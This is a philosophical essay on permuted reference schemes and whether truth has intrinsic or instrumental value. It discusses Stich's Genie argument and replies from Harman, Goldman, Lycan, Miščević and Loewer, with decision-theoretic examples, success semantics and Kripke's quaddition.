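If the only test of a scheme is whether it gives sentences the right truth conditions, every permuted scheme passes, and nothing determines whether *a* refers to the kettle or to the lamp. Quine and Davidson accepted conclusions of this sort. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* points out that Putnam did not. He used the argument against metaphysical realism, by which he meant a view on which even an ideal theory, one that fits every possible observation, could be false. Putnam thought we could always make such a theory true by reinterpreting its words, so he took radical indeterminacy to be a problem for realists.

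Permuted schemes also support the charge that it is parochial to favor our own reference relation. Gamester and Williams imagine a community, the Permutes, who use the word "refers" for a permuted relation. When the Permutes say that "Boris Johnson" refers to a certain toothbrush, they are right in their own language. They also assign the same truth conditions to sentences as we do, so it is hard to say what they are missing.

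But under these schemes, true beliefs are neither more nor less useful than true* ones. If a belief has the same truth condition under two functions, it is true in exactly the possible situations in which it is true*, so no one could benefit from having a belief that is true but not true*, or the reverse. The same holds for intentions. In an example from Gamester and Williams, Sally intends to trip up Sue. Under a permuted scheme, she intends to trip* Sue*, where trip* and Sue* are the images of the action and the person. If she succeeds, the same event fulfils both intentions. An interpreter may find one description much easier to work with, but that gives Sally no advantage.

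Any argument about the value of true belief therefore needs a scheme that changes truth conditions. Such a scheme is harder to use in an argument for indeterminacy, because evidence about whole sentences may rule it out. Anyone who uses one this way has to show that the evidence doesn't rule it out. The bubble puzzle is an attempt to show this by changing Karl's desires to match his beliefs.

A difference in truth conditions also doesn't always make a difference in usefulness. As long as nobody has beliefs about places where there is XYZ, truth and truth* under the wide water function bring us the same benefits. The best fit function disagrees with common sense about actual beliefs whenever people have attached a legend to the wrong person, but the disagreement has practical consequences only if somebody acts on one of those beliefs.

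## Stich's argument that the commonsense choice is arbitrary

Stich used schemes that change truth conditions to argue that most people, on reflection, would not want true beliefs for their own sake. He came to the subject by wondering how people might reason better, after psychologists had found that bright people, under no pressure, often did badly on tests of reasoning. Stich explains that we would need to know how to change the way people form beliefs and which changes would be improvements. A natural answer is that a change is an improvement if it leaves people with more true beliefs and fewer false ones. Stich attacked this answer in chapter 5 of *The Fragmentation of Reason*.

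### The Genie's offer

To set practical difficulties aside, Stich imagines a powerful Genie who offers to change how we form and revise beliefs while leaving the rest of the world as it is. The Genie tells us only what each change would lead to. One would give us more justified beliefs and fewer unjustified ones than we would otherwise have, and another would give us more true beliefs and fewer false ones. Stich asks which of these offers would tempt us.

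We might value true beliefs instrumentally, because we expect them to bring us something else, such as better health, or intrinsically, for their own sake. Whether they have instrumental value is a separate question. Suppose the Genie guarantees that the change will make no difference to our health, our wealth or anything else we care about. Anyone who still wants it values true beliefs intrinsically. Stich thinks most people who understood the offer would not find it especially tempting.

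### The argument in steps

We can set out his reasoning about intrinsic value as follows:

1. Many different functions take belief states to truth conditions, and each of them defines its own version of truth.
2. We inherited the commonsense function from our culture or our biology. We did not choose it after comparing it with the others.
3. Nothing else about the commonsense function marks it out from its rivals.
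4. Most people would not value meeting a standard for its own sake if they saw clearly that it was one of many, that they had merely inherited it, and that nothing else marked it out.
5. So most people, if they saw the matter clearly, would not value true beliefs for their own sake.

Premise 1 is hard to deny if a function is just a way of pairing one set of things with another. Labinaz (2016), in *Questioning Stephen Stich's Epistemic Pragmatism*, quotes Stich's remark that if we can map one set to another in one way, we can do it in many. Premise 2 is plausible too, since hardly anyone has compared interpretation functions.

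Premise 3 is more doubtful. Stich supports it mainly by arguing that the commonsense function relies on a complicated and quirky mixture of causal links, which makes it hard to believe that there is anything special about it. But something messy can still be special, just as a city's haphazard-looking bus routes may suit its residents better than a neat grid would. The premise would also be false if some objective feature of the world, or the needs of explanation, favored one scheme over the rest.

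Stich makes the same kind of argument about justification. He borrows Alvin Goldman's account, on which a belief is justified if the process that produced it would yield a high proportion of true beliefs in "normal worlds". These are the possible worlds in which our general beliefs about the world are true. But we could just as easily test the process in the actual world, or in worlds where medieval physics is true, and each choice would define another notion, justified*. Stich says he would not know how to choose if the Genie offered him more justified beliefs or more justified* ones.

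He says that people who value true beliefs for their own sake make "a profoundly conservative choice", because they take one of their basic values from tradition without examining it. A radical who rejects everything her parents believed can still be conservative in this sense if she wants her beliefs to be true rather than true*, because she got that preference from the same tradition as they did.

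### Whether people would stop caring

Premise 4 is a prediction about people, and it isn't true of everything they value. Parents may know that their daughter is set apart from other children only by being theirs, and still love her for her own sake.

The philosopher Michael Bishop thinks truth is like this. He accepts Stich's arguments that we have no good reason to value true beliefs, but thinks we are stuck valuing them anyway. He compares truth to the prodigal son, whom we embrace even though we know he doesn't deserve it. Stich replies that Bishop has no evidence for this, and that he would need to show people would still be attracted to truth after accepting Stich's account of what it is. The demand for evidence is fair, but premise 4 is also a prediction about how people would react to that account, and Stich has no studies to support it either.

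Loewer doubts that we could put Stich's conclusion into practice. Anyone who has the concept of truth and believes that it is raining is committed to that belief being true. If she knows that a policy will give her a false belief, she can't coherently follow the policy and keep the belief. This problem doesn't arise if the Genie changes her mind from outside, or if she forgets which policy she chose, a case Loewer himself imagines. Loewer's point makes it harder to see how we could knowingly aim at something other than truth, but it doesn't show that truth is valuable.

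Miščević also objects that if truth has no value, Stich shouldn't care whether his own claim is true. Stich could answer that he wants people to accept the claim because accepting it would do good. Miščević replies that the truth of at least this claim would then matter. But it would matter only for its effects, so Stich could accept this and still deny that truth has intrinsic value.

### Idiosyncrasy without disagreement

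Goldman, one of four critics who discussed the book in a 1991 symposium, thought the argument depended on the possibility of cultures with different standards for evaluating beliefs. Stich replied that he had mentioned other cultures only to make the problem vivid. His point was that the alternatives exist, "whether or not anybody actually uses them", and that nothing is special about ours except that we use them.

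The numbered argument supports him on this. Suppose every human who ever lived had used the commonsense function. Premise 1 would still be true, because the function that pairs "water" with H₂O or XYZ would exist even if no one had thought of it. Premise 2 would also be true, though we would probably attribute our use of the commonsense function to biology rather than culture. So no result of the Gödel experiments could refute the argument.

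Universal agreement might still matter indirectly. In his later replies, Stich admits that the book's assumption that standards for evaluating beliefs vary between cultures was "little more than a guess". Even if everyone did share some judgements about knowledge, he says, this would not by itself make them reliable. We would need to know why everyone has them, because some explanations would encourage us to trust the judgements and others would cast doubt on them. The same goes for reference. If all human beings used one function because it was better than its rivals at something important, premise 3 would be false because of what the function does, not because everyone shares it.

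### Truth in one's own language of thought

Gilbert Harman, another of the critics, distinguished two notions of truth. The transcendent notion applies to anybody's beliefs. To use it on a stranger, we need a rule for when the stranger's inner sentences are true. The immanent notion applies only to sentences in one's own language of thought. I don't need a theory of reference to say that my thought "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, because I am already using the thought. Harman held that Stich's argument doesn't work against someone who values immanent truth.

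Stich replies with the example of a schoolboy who hears a scientist say, "Hydrogen has a valence of +1." The boy has no concept of valence, so he can't state an immanent truth condition for the scientist's belief. The Genie offers to give him many new scientific concepts, along with beliefs that leading scientists share. The boy refuses, because he values immanent truth and none of the new beliefs could be immanently true. Stich concludes that people who value transcendent truth are epistemic conservatives, while those who value immanent truth are "epistemic reactionaries".

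The boy's refusal would be foolish, but it doesn't follow from what he values. By his present notion, the new beliefs would be neither immanently true nor immanently false, so caring about immanent truth gives him no reason to accept the offer, and no reason to refuse it unless the new beliefs would replace old ones. He might accept it out of curiosity about hydrogen.

The reply also leaves Harman's objection to premise 1 unanswered. If I only want my own thoughts to be true in the immanent sense, I am not choosing an interpretation function from a large family, so the family's size doesn't matter. Stich says that the argument from idiosyncrasy is about the transcendent notion. He uses a different argument against the immanent one, starting from the fact that the commonsense function is partial. Anyone who valued only true beliefs would see no benefit in having a mind to which the function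 doesn't apply, however useful that mind might be. Immanent truth applies to even fewer minds, so Stich thinks that valuing it is even more restrictive.

### Adding standards or keeping the old one

Goldman suggested that if other languages contain other standards for evaluating beliefs, "we might simply add the others to our repertoire". Stich agrees that we could learn to apply them, as an anthropologist learns another society's kinship terms. But learning to apply a standard doesn't make us care about it. Some culture might value beliefs for agreeing with a sacred text, and an outsider could become expert at identifying those beliefs without valuing them any more for that agreement.

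This is a good answer if Goldman meant that we should value every standard we come across. A more modest version of his idea is that we can go on valuing our own standard after we learn that there are others, just as people usually go on loving their native language after they hear another one. Miriam Solomon objects to premise 4 along these lines in her 1994 review of *The Fragmentation of Reason*. She argues that even if several notions of truth are acceptable, we needn't stop caring about truth. We need only give up the view that there is a single correct set of true sentences. She thinks the book assumes that anyone who really cares about truth would find this unacceptable.

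Solomon also says that Stich never shows that the rivals differ much from truth, only that an occasional true sentence could be false*. But *True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable* (2010) describes a rival function that pairs each belief with the negation of its ordinary content, so that a belief is true* if and only if it is false.

But truth differs from this rival in more than inheritance, because ordinary deduction preserves truth but not truth*. In the toy system, *Fa* is true because the kettle is hot, and *Gb* is false because the lamp isn't red. The conjunction "*Fa* and *Gb*" is false, so it is true* under the negating function. *Fa* is true, so it is false*. The system can therefore infer a false* belief, *Fa*, from a true* conjunction.

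This test rules out the negating function but not the more moderate rivals. If a function changes only what names and predicates stand for and keeps the rule of composition, valid inferences from true* beliefs lead only to true* beliefs. The function that pairs "water" with H₂O or XYZ passes the test, and so does the one that pairs "Jonah" with Samues. Premise 3 is therefore false if it covers every function, but deduction alone gives us no reason to prefer the commonsense function to either of these two.

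The negating function also shows why nobody could value truth under all functions equally. Every function has a partner that reverses it, and each belief is true under exactly one of the two. So for any ten beliefs, the number true under a function plus the number true under its partner is ten. A person who gave every function equal weight would have no reason to prefer one set of ten beliefs to another. Goldman proposed adding only the standards that people actually use, which avoids this result, but then we need a reason to count those and ignore the rest.

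William Lycan, a third critic, agreed with Stich that truth loses much of its philosophical interest once we compare it with its close relatives. He defended truth the way we might defend driving on the right. Either side of the road would do, but everyone has to use the same one, and switching is expensive. Truth similarly helps people communicate, so they should keep it rather than convert "gratuitously and expensively" to something similar.

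Stich isn't convinced that people use the notion of truth much in communicating. He also thinks the comparison with driving is misleading, because a road has only two sides but there are a great many semantic notions. Drivers can't move gradually from one side to the other, whereas speakers might reach a better notion through a series of small changes. Such changes do happen. When astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006, "Pluto is a planet" became false as they used the word, and people could still discuss Pluto with anyone who hadn't heard the news.

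Lycan's defense applies to premise 3, because common use gives the commonsense function a real advantage over its rivals, though only an instrumental one. Drivers in France don't value driving on the right for its own sake, and if the same is true of how we value truth, Stich's conclusion about intrinsic value stands.

### Whether desires are in the same position

Harman and Goldman both suggested that Stich's argument would prove too much. An interpretation function assigns satisfaction conditions to desires, just as it assigns truth conditions to beliefs. So if we have no reason to want true beliefs rather than true* ones, it seems that we also have no reason to want our desires satisfied rather than satisfied*, which is hard to believe.

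Stich worried about this objection for a long time while writing the book. He answers that the Genie offers to change how we form beliefs and leaves the world alone. The corresponding offer would be to change how we form desires so that the world as it is satisfies more of them, not to change the world to suit our desires. Stich compares this offer to Stoicism and says that most people aren't even tempted by it.

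This shows that people wouldn't accept just any sacrifice to have a higher proportion of their desires satisfied. But Harman and Goldman can appeal to what we want from the Genie of the lamp. Suppose a father wishes for his daughter Ann to recover from an illness. Under a scheme that swaps the referents of "Ann" and "Beth", a stranger's name, his wish is satisfied* if and only if Beth recovers. If the Genie cured Beth and left Ann ill, nobody would think the father had received something just as good. He prefers satisfaction to satisfaction*, and learning that the commonsense function is idiosyncratic would not change his mind.

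Premise 4 therefore looks false for desires. Stich could reply that the father cares about Ann and not about interpretation functions, so his preference doesn't involve valuing an inherited standard for its own sake. This seems right, but people who care about truth can say the same. They may care whether Ann is getting better, and want a true belief about it for that reason.

### The two biblical scholars

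Miščević develops this thought with an example of two scholars who study the book of Jonah. One follows the causal scheme and looks for the man who first bore the name. The other wants to find whoever was inside the fish and preached in Nineveh, and he uses "Jonah" to mean that man. He has spent ten years investigating whether "Jonah was a Moabite" is true in his sense. On Miščević's reading, Stich's argument implies that people who follow the causal scheme would say that this second scholar isn't interested in truth and that his interest is inappropriate. But surely they would say he wants the truth about a different man.

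Miščević concludes that the scholars share an aim, which he calls positive correlation between their sentences and the world. He compares them to speakers of different languages. A biologist who speaks only English wants her English sentences to be true, and a Croatian colleague wants the same for Croatian ones. We don't say they have different values, or that the biologist is narrow-minded because she has never tried to say anything true in Croatian. If this is right, Stich has misdescribed what people value. Premises 1 to 3 could still be true of the commonsense function, but people would be using it as a means to a more general goal and could respect someone who used another means.

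The example doesn't quite support this. The second scholar has told us that he uses "Jonah" for the man in the story. Common sense allows new uses of old names, such as calling a hedgehog Napoleon, so the commonsense function itself pairs his word with Samues. We respect him because he is looking for the truth by our own standard. To test Miščević's claim, we would need a single belief, held by one person, that was true under the commonsense function and false* under another, and then ask whether people cared about the difference.

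Positive correlation is also too easy to achieve if any function will do. Miščević sees this, and describes an Impartial Inquirer who takes a set of sentences and looks for the interpretation that makes the most of them true. If his sentences look like mathematical physics but fit no physical facts, he is happy to read them as statements about nineteenth-century German operas, provided that makes most of them true. The Common Inquirer instead wants to know where Mary is, so she fixes what "Mary is in the room" means before she finds out whether it is true. It doesn't interest her that the sentence would be true if it meant something else, just as no one gets rich by learning that "you have a million dollars" is true if "dollars" means punches.

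This is a convincing description of ordinary inquiry, and it answers the suggestion that an open-minded person would compare interpretations and choose among them. But then people value correlation under a function that their topic has already fixed. Stich could ask why the topic should be Mary rather than whatever "Mary" refers* to. In the later *Relativism-pragmatism and the goals of cognition* (1995), Miščević answers that we have no such choice with the language of thought. This is plausible, because we would have to use our thoughts, with the contents they already have, to consider the alternatives. But it doesn't show that our function is better than the others, so Stich could accept that we can't choose it and still keep premise 3.

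L. Jonathan Cohen, the remaining critic in the symposium, allowed that people can differ about which world would be best, but insisted that "there is only one world to be known". Stich suspected that Cohen was on to something and admitted that he didn't know how to answer. But the remark doesn't refute premise 1, because the rival functions all pair beliefs with conditions in the same world and differ in which condition they pair with each belief.

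### Caring whether it is raining

Miščević's slogan is that to care about the truth of "p" is to care about p. Someone who wonders whether it is true that Mary loves him is wondering about Mary, not about his own brain or its relation to her. This fits well with deflationism, the view that truth has no hidden nature to discover. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997), deflationists think it is a mistake to say that truth consists in correspondence to the facts, coherence with a set of beliefs, or what people would accept at the ideal limit of inquiry. On their view, to say that it is true that snow is white is to say little more than that snow is white.

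A deflationist can therefore reject the second half of premise 1. Stich assumes that truth is a complicated relation built out of reference, so that replacing reference with reference* gives us a competing relation, truth*. For the deflationist, a different reference scheme gives us a different question, such as whether Thales drank something that is either H₂O or XYZ, rather than whether he drank H₂O. We can be curious about either question or both, and it isn't conservative to be curious about the one we happened to ask.

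This is a strong reply to the charge of conservatism. When a mother wants to know whether her child has a fever, she is thinking about the child, and she may never have had a view about interpretation functions. Caring equally about some other state of affairs that a different function pairs with her belief would not make her more open-minded.

But the reply explains only why people care about particular matters. The Genie offers more true beliefs without telling us what they will be about. The mother may not care how many blades of grass are in the park, and so may not want a true belief about it. Her concern for her child doesn't give her a wish for true beliefs regardless of topic, and if she has that wish, it needs another explanation. Miščević here appeals to the role of beliefs in guiding action, which would again make their value instrumental.

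Some philosophers sympathetic to deflationism accept part of Stich's conclusion. *Truths are Valuable, Truth isn't* (auf der Straße 2013) defends a minimalist theory of truth and denies that anyone pursues truth for its own sake. On this account, true beliefs are useful because agents who are right about the world tend to succeed, and we can explain their success without mentioning truth as such. A deflationist may therefore reject Stich's first premise and still agree that truth has no intrinsic value.

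Like Harman's immanent notion, the deflationist reply works best for our own present thoughts. I can turn "Is my belief that it is raining true?" into "Is it raining?" because I already understand the belief. I can't do this with a stranger's brain state, or with a state I would have after the Genie altered my mind, until I know which sentence of mine matches it. Finding that sentence requires an interpretation function, and different functions may match the same state with different sentences.

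## Whether success in action favours truth over its rivals

People who don't value truth for its own sake may still want true beliefs because these help them achieve their other goals. If true* beliefs help less, there is a reason to prefer the commonsense function besides our having inherited it, and premise 3 of Stich's argument is false. Stich thought it would be hard to show that true beliefs help more, because a false belief is sometimes more useful than a true one.

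### Harry's flight

In Stich's example, Harry knows that his plane leaves at either eight or nine in the morning, and he believes that it leaves at nine. In fact it leaves at eight and is going to crash. Harry arrives too late to board, so his false belief saves his life.

The example also supplies a rival to truth. An interpretation function could swap the truth conditions of two beliefs, that the plane leaves at eight and that it leaves at nine, and otherwise agree with common sense. Loewer calls a belief "true%" if the condition this function assigns to it holds. Harry's belief that the plane leaves at nine is true%, because the plane leaves at eight. He is better off with this belief than with a true one. We can define a similar function for any case in which a false belief helps someone. Stich concluded that a defender of truth has to show that truth serves us better than all of these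 rivals, not just better than falsehood.

*True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable*, by the philosopher Chase Wrenn, objects that truth can be a good means to our ends without being the best one, just as a moped may be a good way to get to work even if there are faster ways. This is right, but it doesn't help us choose an interpretation function, because for that we need to know whether truth does better than truth*.

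### What accurate information is worth

Suppose someone draws a card at random from a full pack. You win $1,000 if it isn't an ace and lose $1,000 if it is. This is an excellent bet, even if the card turns out to be an ace. Loewer thinks Harry's true belief would have been like this bet. The instrumental value of a belief is its expected value, which depends on how likely the belief is to lead to good results, and planes hardly ever crash.

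To see how this favors truth, suppose Dana is deciding whether to take an umbrella. She thinks there is a 0.3 chance of rain, and the numbers measure how much she would like each outcome.

| | Rain (0.3) | Dry (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the umbrella | 8 | 6 | 6.6 |
| Leaves it at home | 0 | 10 | 7.0 |

If Dana acts on what she already thinks, she leaves the umbrella at home, which is worth 7.0. If she can first find out for free whether it will rain, she takes the umbrella on wet days and leaves it on dry ones, which is worth 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 10 = 9.4.

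Another interpretation function swaps the truth conditions of "it will rain" and "it will stay dry". If Dana gains beliefs that are true* under this function, she will leave the umbrella at home when it rains and carry it when it doesn't. The expected value is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, which is less than she would get with no new information.

A forecast that is right only 80% of the time, whatever the weather, also raises the value of Dana's decision, to 8.36. If the forecast is right only 52% of the time, a forecast of rain raises her probability of rain to about 0.32. She should take the umbrella only if this probability is above one third, so she ignores the forecast and her decision is still worth 7.0.

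Free information never lowers the expected utility of a Bayesian agent's decision, meaning an agent who assigns probabilities and utilities consistently, revises the probabilities by Bayes' theorem and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Write *e* for what she might learn, *a* for an act and *U*(*a* | *e*) for the expected utility of the act once she has learned *e*. Then:

Σ *P*(*e*) × max *U*(*a* | *e*) ≥ max Σ *P*(*e*) × *U*(*a* | *e*)

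The left side is the value of learning first and then choosing the best act. The right side is the value of choosing one act now and keeping to it whatever the agent learns. The left side can't be smaller, because after learning something, she can still do what she would have done anyway.

Loewer applies the same reasoning to Harry, who must leave home at seven to catch the eight o'clock plane.

| | Leaves at 8, would crash (0.01) | Leaves at 8, safe (0.49) | Leaves at 9, earlier plane crashes (0.01) | Leaves at 9, no crash (0.49) |
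|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry goes at seven | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Harry goes at eight | 8 | 8 | 11 | 11 |

Without further information, Harry should go at seven, which is worth 9.9. Finding out when his plane leaves raises this to 10.4. A policy of acquiring true% beliefs is worth only 9.0 (Loewer prints 8.9, apparently a slip), because he would leave late for the early plane and early for the late one. So Harry had good reason to prefer true beliefs, although a true% one would have saved him.

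One property is still more useful to Harry than truth. Loewer calls a belief about the departure time "true!" if acting on it would have the best actual consequences for Harry. True! beliefs are worth 10.48 to him, slightly more than true beliefs about the departure time. But to acquire them he would have to find out whether his plane leaves at eight and arrives safely, and a true belief about that would also be worth 10.48. True! beliefs do better only because they contain information about the crash. This is a good reply to anyone who says that Harry should aim at something other than truth, but anyone who gives it has to concede that truth is not the most useful property a belief can have.

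### How far the result extends

No human always reasons like a Bayesian agent, but Loewer treats doing so as an ideal, like having consistent beliefs. He argues that anyone who accepts this ideal is committed to seeking the truth about matters that affect her decisions. The argument doesn't show that she should seek the truth about other matters. She also shouldn't seek it when she would lose more utility than she gains. For example, if getting the perfect forecast meant giving up more than 2.4 units of utility, Dana would do better without it.

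The result also depends on Dana not knowing that her beliefs are swapped. If she knew, she could treat "it will rain" as a sign of dry weather and get 9.4 again. The calculations also compare only true beliefs with false ones, so they don't cover Stich's suggestion that inner states with no truth conditions might serve their owner better than beliefs do.

The result so far uses the agent's own probabilities, and Loewer extends it only partly to objective value. Learning exactly which possibility is actual is best whatever the objective probabilities are, but partial information can do harm. If the eight o'clock plane has more than a 30% chance of crashing while Harry still thinks the chance is 2%, a policy of acquiring true% beliefs has a higher objective expected value than a policy of acquiring true ones. Loewer grants that we might always be in situations like this.

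His evidence that we aren't is mostly inductive. People who look at accurate train schedules catch more trains, and doctors who run tests before treating patients get better results. He also rejects Stich's suggestion that truth is unlikely to be useful because it is quirky and depends on our intuitions. Money also depends on people's attitudes, but no one concludes that it is worthless.

This is strong evidence that true beliefs are usually more useful than false ones. But it doesn't count against the wide water function, which matches common sense on all of these beliefs.

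### Gruth and evolution

Lycan, who had defended truth as a useful convention, also described a truth-like property he called "gruth". He thought beliefs with this property would serve us better than true ones, but that natural selection could never have produced creatures who reliably had them, because people's lives differ too much and too unpredictably. For example, Harry needs a false belief about a plane, and somebody else needs one about a bridge. Lycan concluded that evolution could hardly do better than to give us methods that tend to produce true beliefs.

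Stich agreed that selection could not have produced gruth, but he doubted that it had been good at producing truth. He and Lycan both thought that an odd relation between brain states and the world makes beliefs true. If the relation is as odd as they thought, it would be strange for selection to favour it. Stich called the question "brutely empirical" and admitted that neither he nor Lycan had much evidence.

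The philosophers Roche and Sober show that animals that risk forming false beliefs can be fitter than animals that avoid the risk. Suppose that one rustle in twenty comes from a predator, that running away lowers an animal's fitness by 1 unit, and that staying put when there is a predator lowers it by 100. An animal that always believes there is a predator is wrong 95% of the time but loses only 1 unit per rustle, whereas an animal that never believes it is right 95% of the time but loses an average of 5 units per rustle.

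An animal that always knew the truth would lose only 0.05, so this doesn't contradict the result about free information. But selection works with limited senses and nervous systems, and accuracy takes resources. Lycan's argument is therefore a reason to set gruth aside as unattainable, but only weak evidence that evolution made our beliefs true.

### Whether truth explains success

Loewer says that true beliefs are valuable to seek because they are true. Wrenn denies this in *True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable*, where he imagines two brands of hammer, one sturdy and blue, the other fragile and yellow. The blue hammers drive nails better because they are sturdy, and their color contributes nothing. He argues that truth, like the color, contributes nothing to the usefulness of true beliefs.

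The usual argument that truth is useful starts from beliefs about means and ends. If you believe that doing something will achieve your goal, and the belief is true, then you will achieve the goal if you do it. But acting on such a belief doesn't guarantee that you do what you meant to do. You may correctly believe that aspirin will cure your headache, but take sugar pills that a prankster has put in the aspirin bottle. You can also succeed by luck when you act on a false belief.

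Wrenn calls a means-end belief "helpful" if acting on it would achieve its goal, and extends the term to other beliefs from which we would infer helpful ones. Some interpretation function makes exactly the helpful beliefs true*. We can construct one by assigning every helpful belief the truth condition that 1 + 1 = 2, and every other belief the truth condition that 1 + 1 = 3. Once we know that a belief is helpful, learning that it is also true tells us nothing more about whether the action will succeed:

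*P*(success | helpful and true) = *P*(success | helpful) = 1

In such a case, one property screens off another from the result. Wrenn takes this to show that truth isn't causally relevant to success and therefore has no instrumental value. He doesn't claim that helpfulness has instrumental value either.

One could object that helpfulness is an artificial property. Wrenn answers that truth is equally artificial, since the commonsense function is such a mixture. But the definition of helpfulness already includes the success we want to explain. Similarly, we could call a hammer "effective" if using it would drive in the nail. Effectiveness would then screen off sturdiness, although sturdiness is Wrenn's own example of a property that explains success. The argument also gives Stich no reason to prefer one of his rivals to truth, because helpfulness screens off true% as easily as it screens off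 truth.

Auf der Straße gives a simpler example to support leaving truth out of the explanation. Suppose green pills make people immortal, and someone who believes this takes one and lives forever. The person succeeds because the pills work and the person believes they do.

A further argument is that success doesn't depend on the causal history that supposedly fixes reference. In *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth*, Wrenn adapts Philip Kitcher's example of Ophelia, who finds her way around Elsinore with a map, by supposing that she has memorized it. Lightning destroys the part of her brain that stores the map, and by coincidence an exact duplicate forms in its place. She finds the cemetery as easily as before. The duplicate has none of the original's causal links to Elsinore, so on a purely causal account it isn't about Elsinore at all. Ophelia still succeeds because of what the map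 makes her do and where things are.

Wrenn uses the example against causal theories of truth, but it also matters for choosing an interpretation function. If success were all we wanted from beliefs, we would have no reason to care which of them had the right causal history.

### Defining content by success

We could use success to say which beliefs are true, instead of asking whether true beliefs lead to success. The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested this in 1927, as Nanay (2012) recounts in *Success semantics*. In Ramsey's example, a chicken avoids certain caterpillars, and this behavior is useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous. He thought we could therefore call such behavior a belief that they are poisonous. In 1990 J. T. Whyte developed this idea into a general theory called success semantics. On this theory, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions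 the belief causes will fulfil the desires that motivate them.

For example, suppose an inner state makes Dana put out buckets when she wants rainwater and leave the garden hose alone when she wants her plants watered. Both actions succeed if it rains, so the state is the belief that it will rain. This explains why the swapped beliefs did so badly. We kept the links between Dana's inner states and her behavior and changed only the conditions under which each state arose. On Whyte's theory, those links rule out the swapped function as an interpretation of Dana.

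Success usually depends on several beliefs at once. I may be right that the cookies are in the cupboard but fail to get them because I wrongly think the cupboard is upstairs. The standard reply is to look at many actions that involve the same belief alongside different other beliefs, and work out what it contributes to each, as we solve simultaneous equations.

Obstacles that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with. All my beliefs about the cookies may be true, and I may still fail to get them because the cupboard is locked. Whyte's solution is that I also believe there are no impediments. Nanay objects that people often act without believing this, when they merely think something might work. If we instead define the extra belief as whatever would guarantee success, the theory becomes true by definition.

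González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, thinks the theory could survive this but still wouldn't isolate the content of a single belief. Suppose I believe that the water in a pot is boiling. I might cook pasta in it, which fails if the pasta is rotten, or use it to calibrate a thermometer, which fails if the water is too salty. Comparing the two actions excludes these conditions from the belief's content, because each affects only one of them, but very low air pressure would ruin both actions. There may always be some obstacle common to everything I am disposed to do. My dispositions then don't settle whether I believe that the water is boiling or that it is boiling and no such obstacle exists.

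Simon Blackburn proposes that a thought is about whatever helps explain why actions based on it typically succeed, when they do. This allows for failures, but González de Prado Salas replies that what counts as an explanation depends on who is asking. To explain how a bird caught an insect, somebody studying flight may mention the state of the air, while somebody else mentions only the insect's path. If González de Prado Salas is right, our interests help determine what the bird represents, and the charge of parochialism applies again.

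Nanay defends a more modest theory, on which a correct representation only makes success more likely. He applies it only to the states that directly guide our movements, such as those representing the position, size and weight of an apple we are reaching for. The theory avoids the problem of obstacles, but it leaves out most of what the debate about reference concerns. In Nanay's example, the state that guides someone about to slap Cary Grant represents where his face is, not who he is. A theory of such states can't settle whether "Gödel" refers to Gödel or Schmidt.

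Degrees of belief cause another problem. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* gives the example of Ida, who believes something to degree 0.5. She may accept a free bet that pays $500 if it is false, and her action then succeeds if her belief is false. This makes the theory hard to combine with Loewer's argument, since his agents have degrees of belief.

Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that if we define content by success, we can no longer use content to explain success, much as we can't explain why a pill puts people to sleep by saying that it is a sleeping pill. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* replies that attributions of content can still provide good explanations. This seems right for particular actions, since we learn something when we hear that Dana's buckets filled because she expected rain and it rained. But if the general link between truth and success holds by definition,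 it gives us no independent reason to value truth.

### Success before interpretation

Whyte's theory uses the contents of desires to define the contents of beliefs, but someone who proposes a rival function will reinterpret desires as well. Suppose a pilgrim wants to visit Jonah's grave and believes it is in the north. The original Jonah is buried in the north, and Samues in the south. On the causal scheme, her belief is true, and when she goes north her desire is satisfied. On the descriptive scheme, her belief is false* and her desire is not satisfied*. If she had believed the grave was in the south, her belief would have been true* and her desire satisfied*.

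So true beliefs lead to satisfied desires, just as true* beliefs lead to satisfied* ones. Success favors truth only if we have already decided that success means satisfaction. Loewer's calculations have the same limitation, because they start with utilities for outcomes such as rain without an umbrella, which assumes we know what the agent wants. That assumption is fair in a reply to Stich's example, where everyone agrees that Harry wants to live, but it can't support a general argument for the commonsense function.

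To avoid this circle, we would need a way to recognize success without interpreting desires. *Success Semantics* (Shojaeenejad, 2017) describes Whyte's 1991 attempt to find one. Roughly, some simple desires are for whatever ends them in a way that makes the person more likely to repeat the behavior. Someone who wants chocolate eats some, stops wanting it, and is more likely to go to the same cupboard next time. But a perfect imitation would have the same effect, so on this account the desire might be for anything that tastes like chocolate.

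Shojaeenejad therefore starts with desires for experiences, such as the taste itself, and uses them to give contents to simple beliefs. Those beliefs then help give contents to more complex desires, and so on. This avoids circularity at the first step, since a taste can satisfy someone whatever she believes. It is less clear that the later steps yield ordinary contents. If two conditions would produce the same experiences in everything a person does, we can't tell from her success which of them she has in mind.

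Water is a case of this kind. A state that makes people drink from a glass when they are thirsty, wash in a river and water their plants leads to success whether the liquid is H₂O or XYZ. Either would quench their thirst, for example. If success is all that fixes content, the belief that there is water in the glass is true if and only if the glass contains H₂O or XYZ, as it is under the interpretation function Stich offered as a rival to ours. A defender of common sense could reply that thirsty people want H₂O, and that XYZ would only seem to satisfy that desire. But that reply relies on the commonsense interpretation of their desires, unless something else, such as biological function, supports it.

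## Whether nature or explanation can single out one scheme

A drink quenches thirst whether the glass contains H₂O or XYZ, so we can't tell from successful action whether "water" refers to H₂O alone or to either liquid. Philosophers have proposed two standards for deciding without appealing to intuitions about names or liquids. Some think certain properties mark real divisions in nature and are therefore better candidates for reference. Others look to biology and cognitive science for the contents that best explain what an animal does.

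### Addition and quaddition

In 1982 Kripke described quaddition, an operation that gives the ordinary sum of two numbers when both are smaller than 57, and gives 5 otherwise. If a woman has never added a number as large as 57, everything she has done with the sign "+" fits both addition and quaddition. What, then, makes 125 rather than 5 her correct answer to "68 + 57"? We can't simply say that it is the answer she would give, because people are also disposed to make mistakes.

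Lewis's solution was that addition is more natural than quaddition. Natural properties, in his sense, account for objective resemblances between things and for their causal powers. The usual example of an unnatural property is Nelson Goodman's grue. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Two grue things may have different colors, so being grue does not make things resemble each other. According to Lewis, a word refers to the most natural candidate that fits the way people use it.

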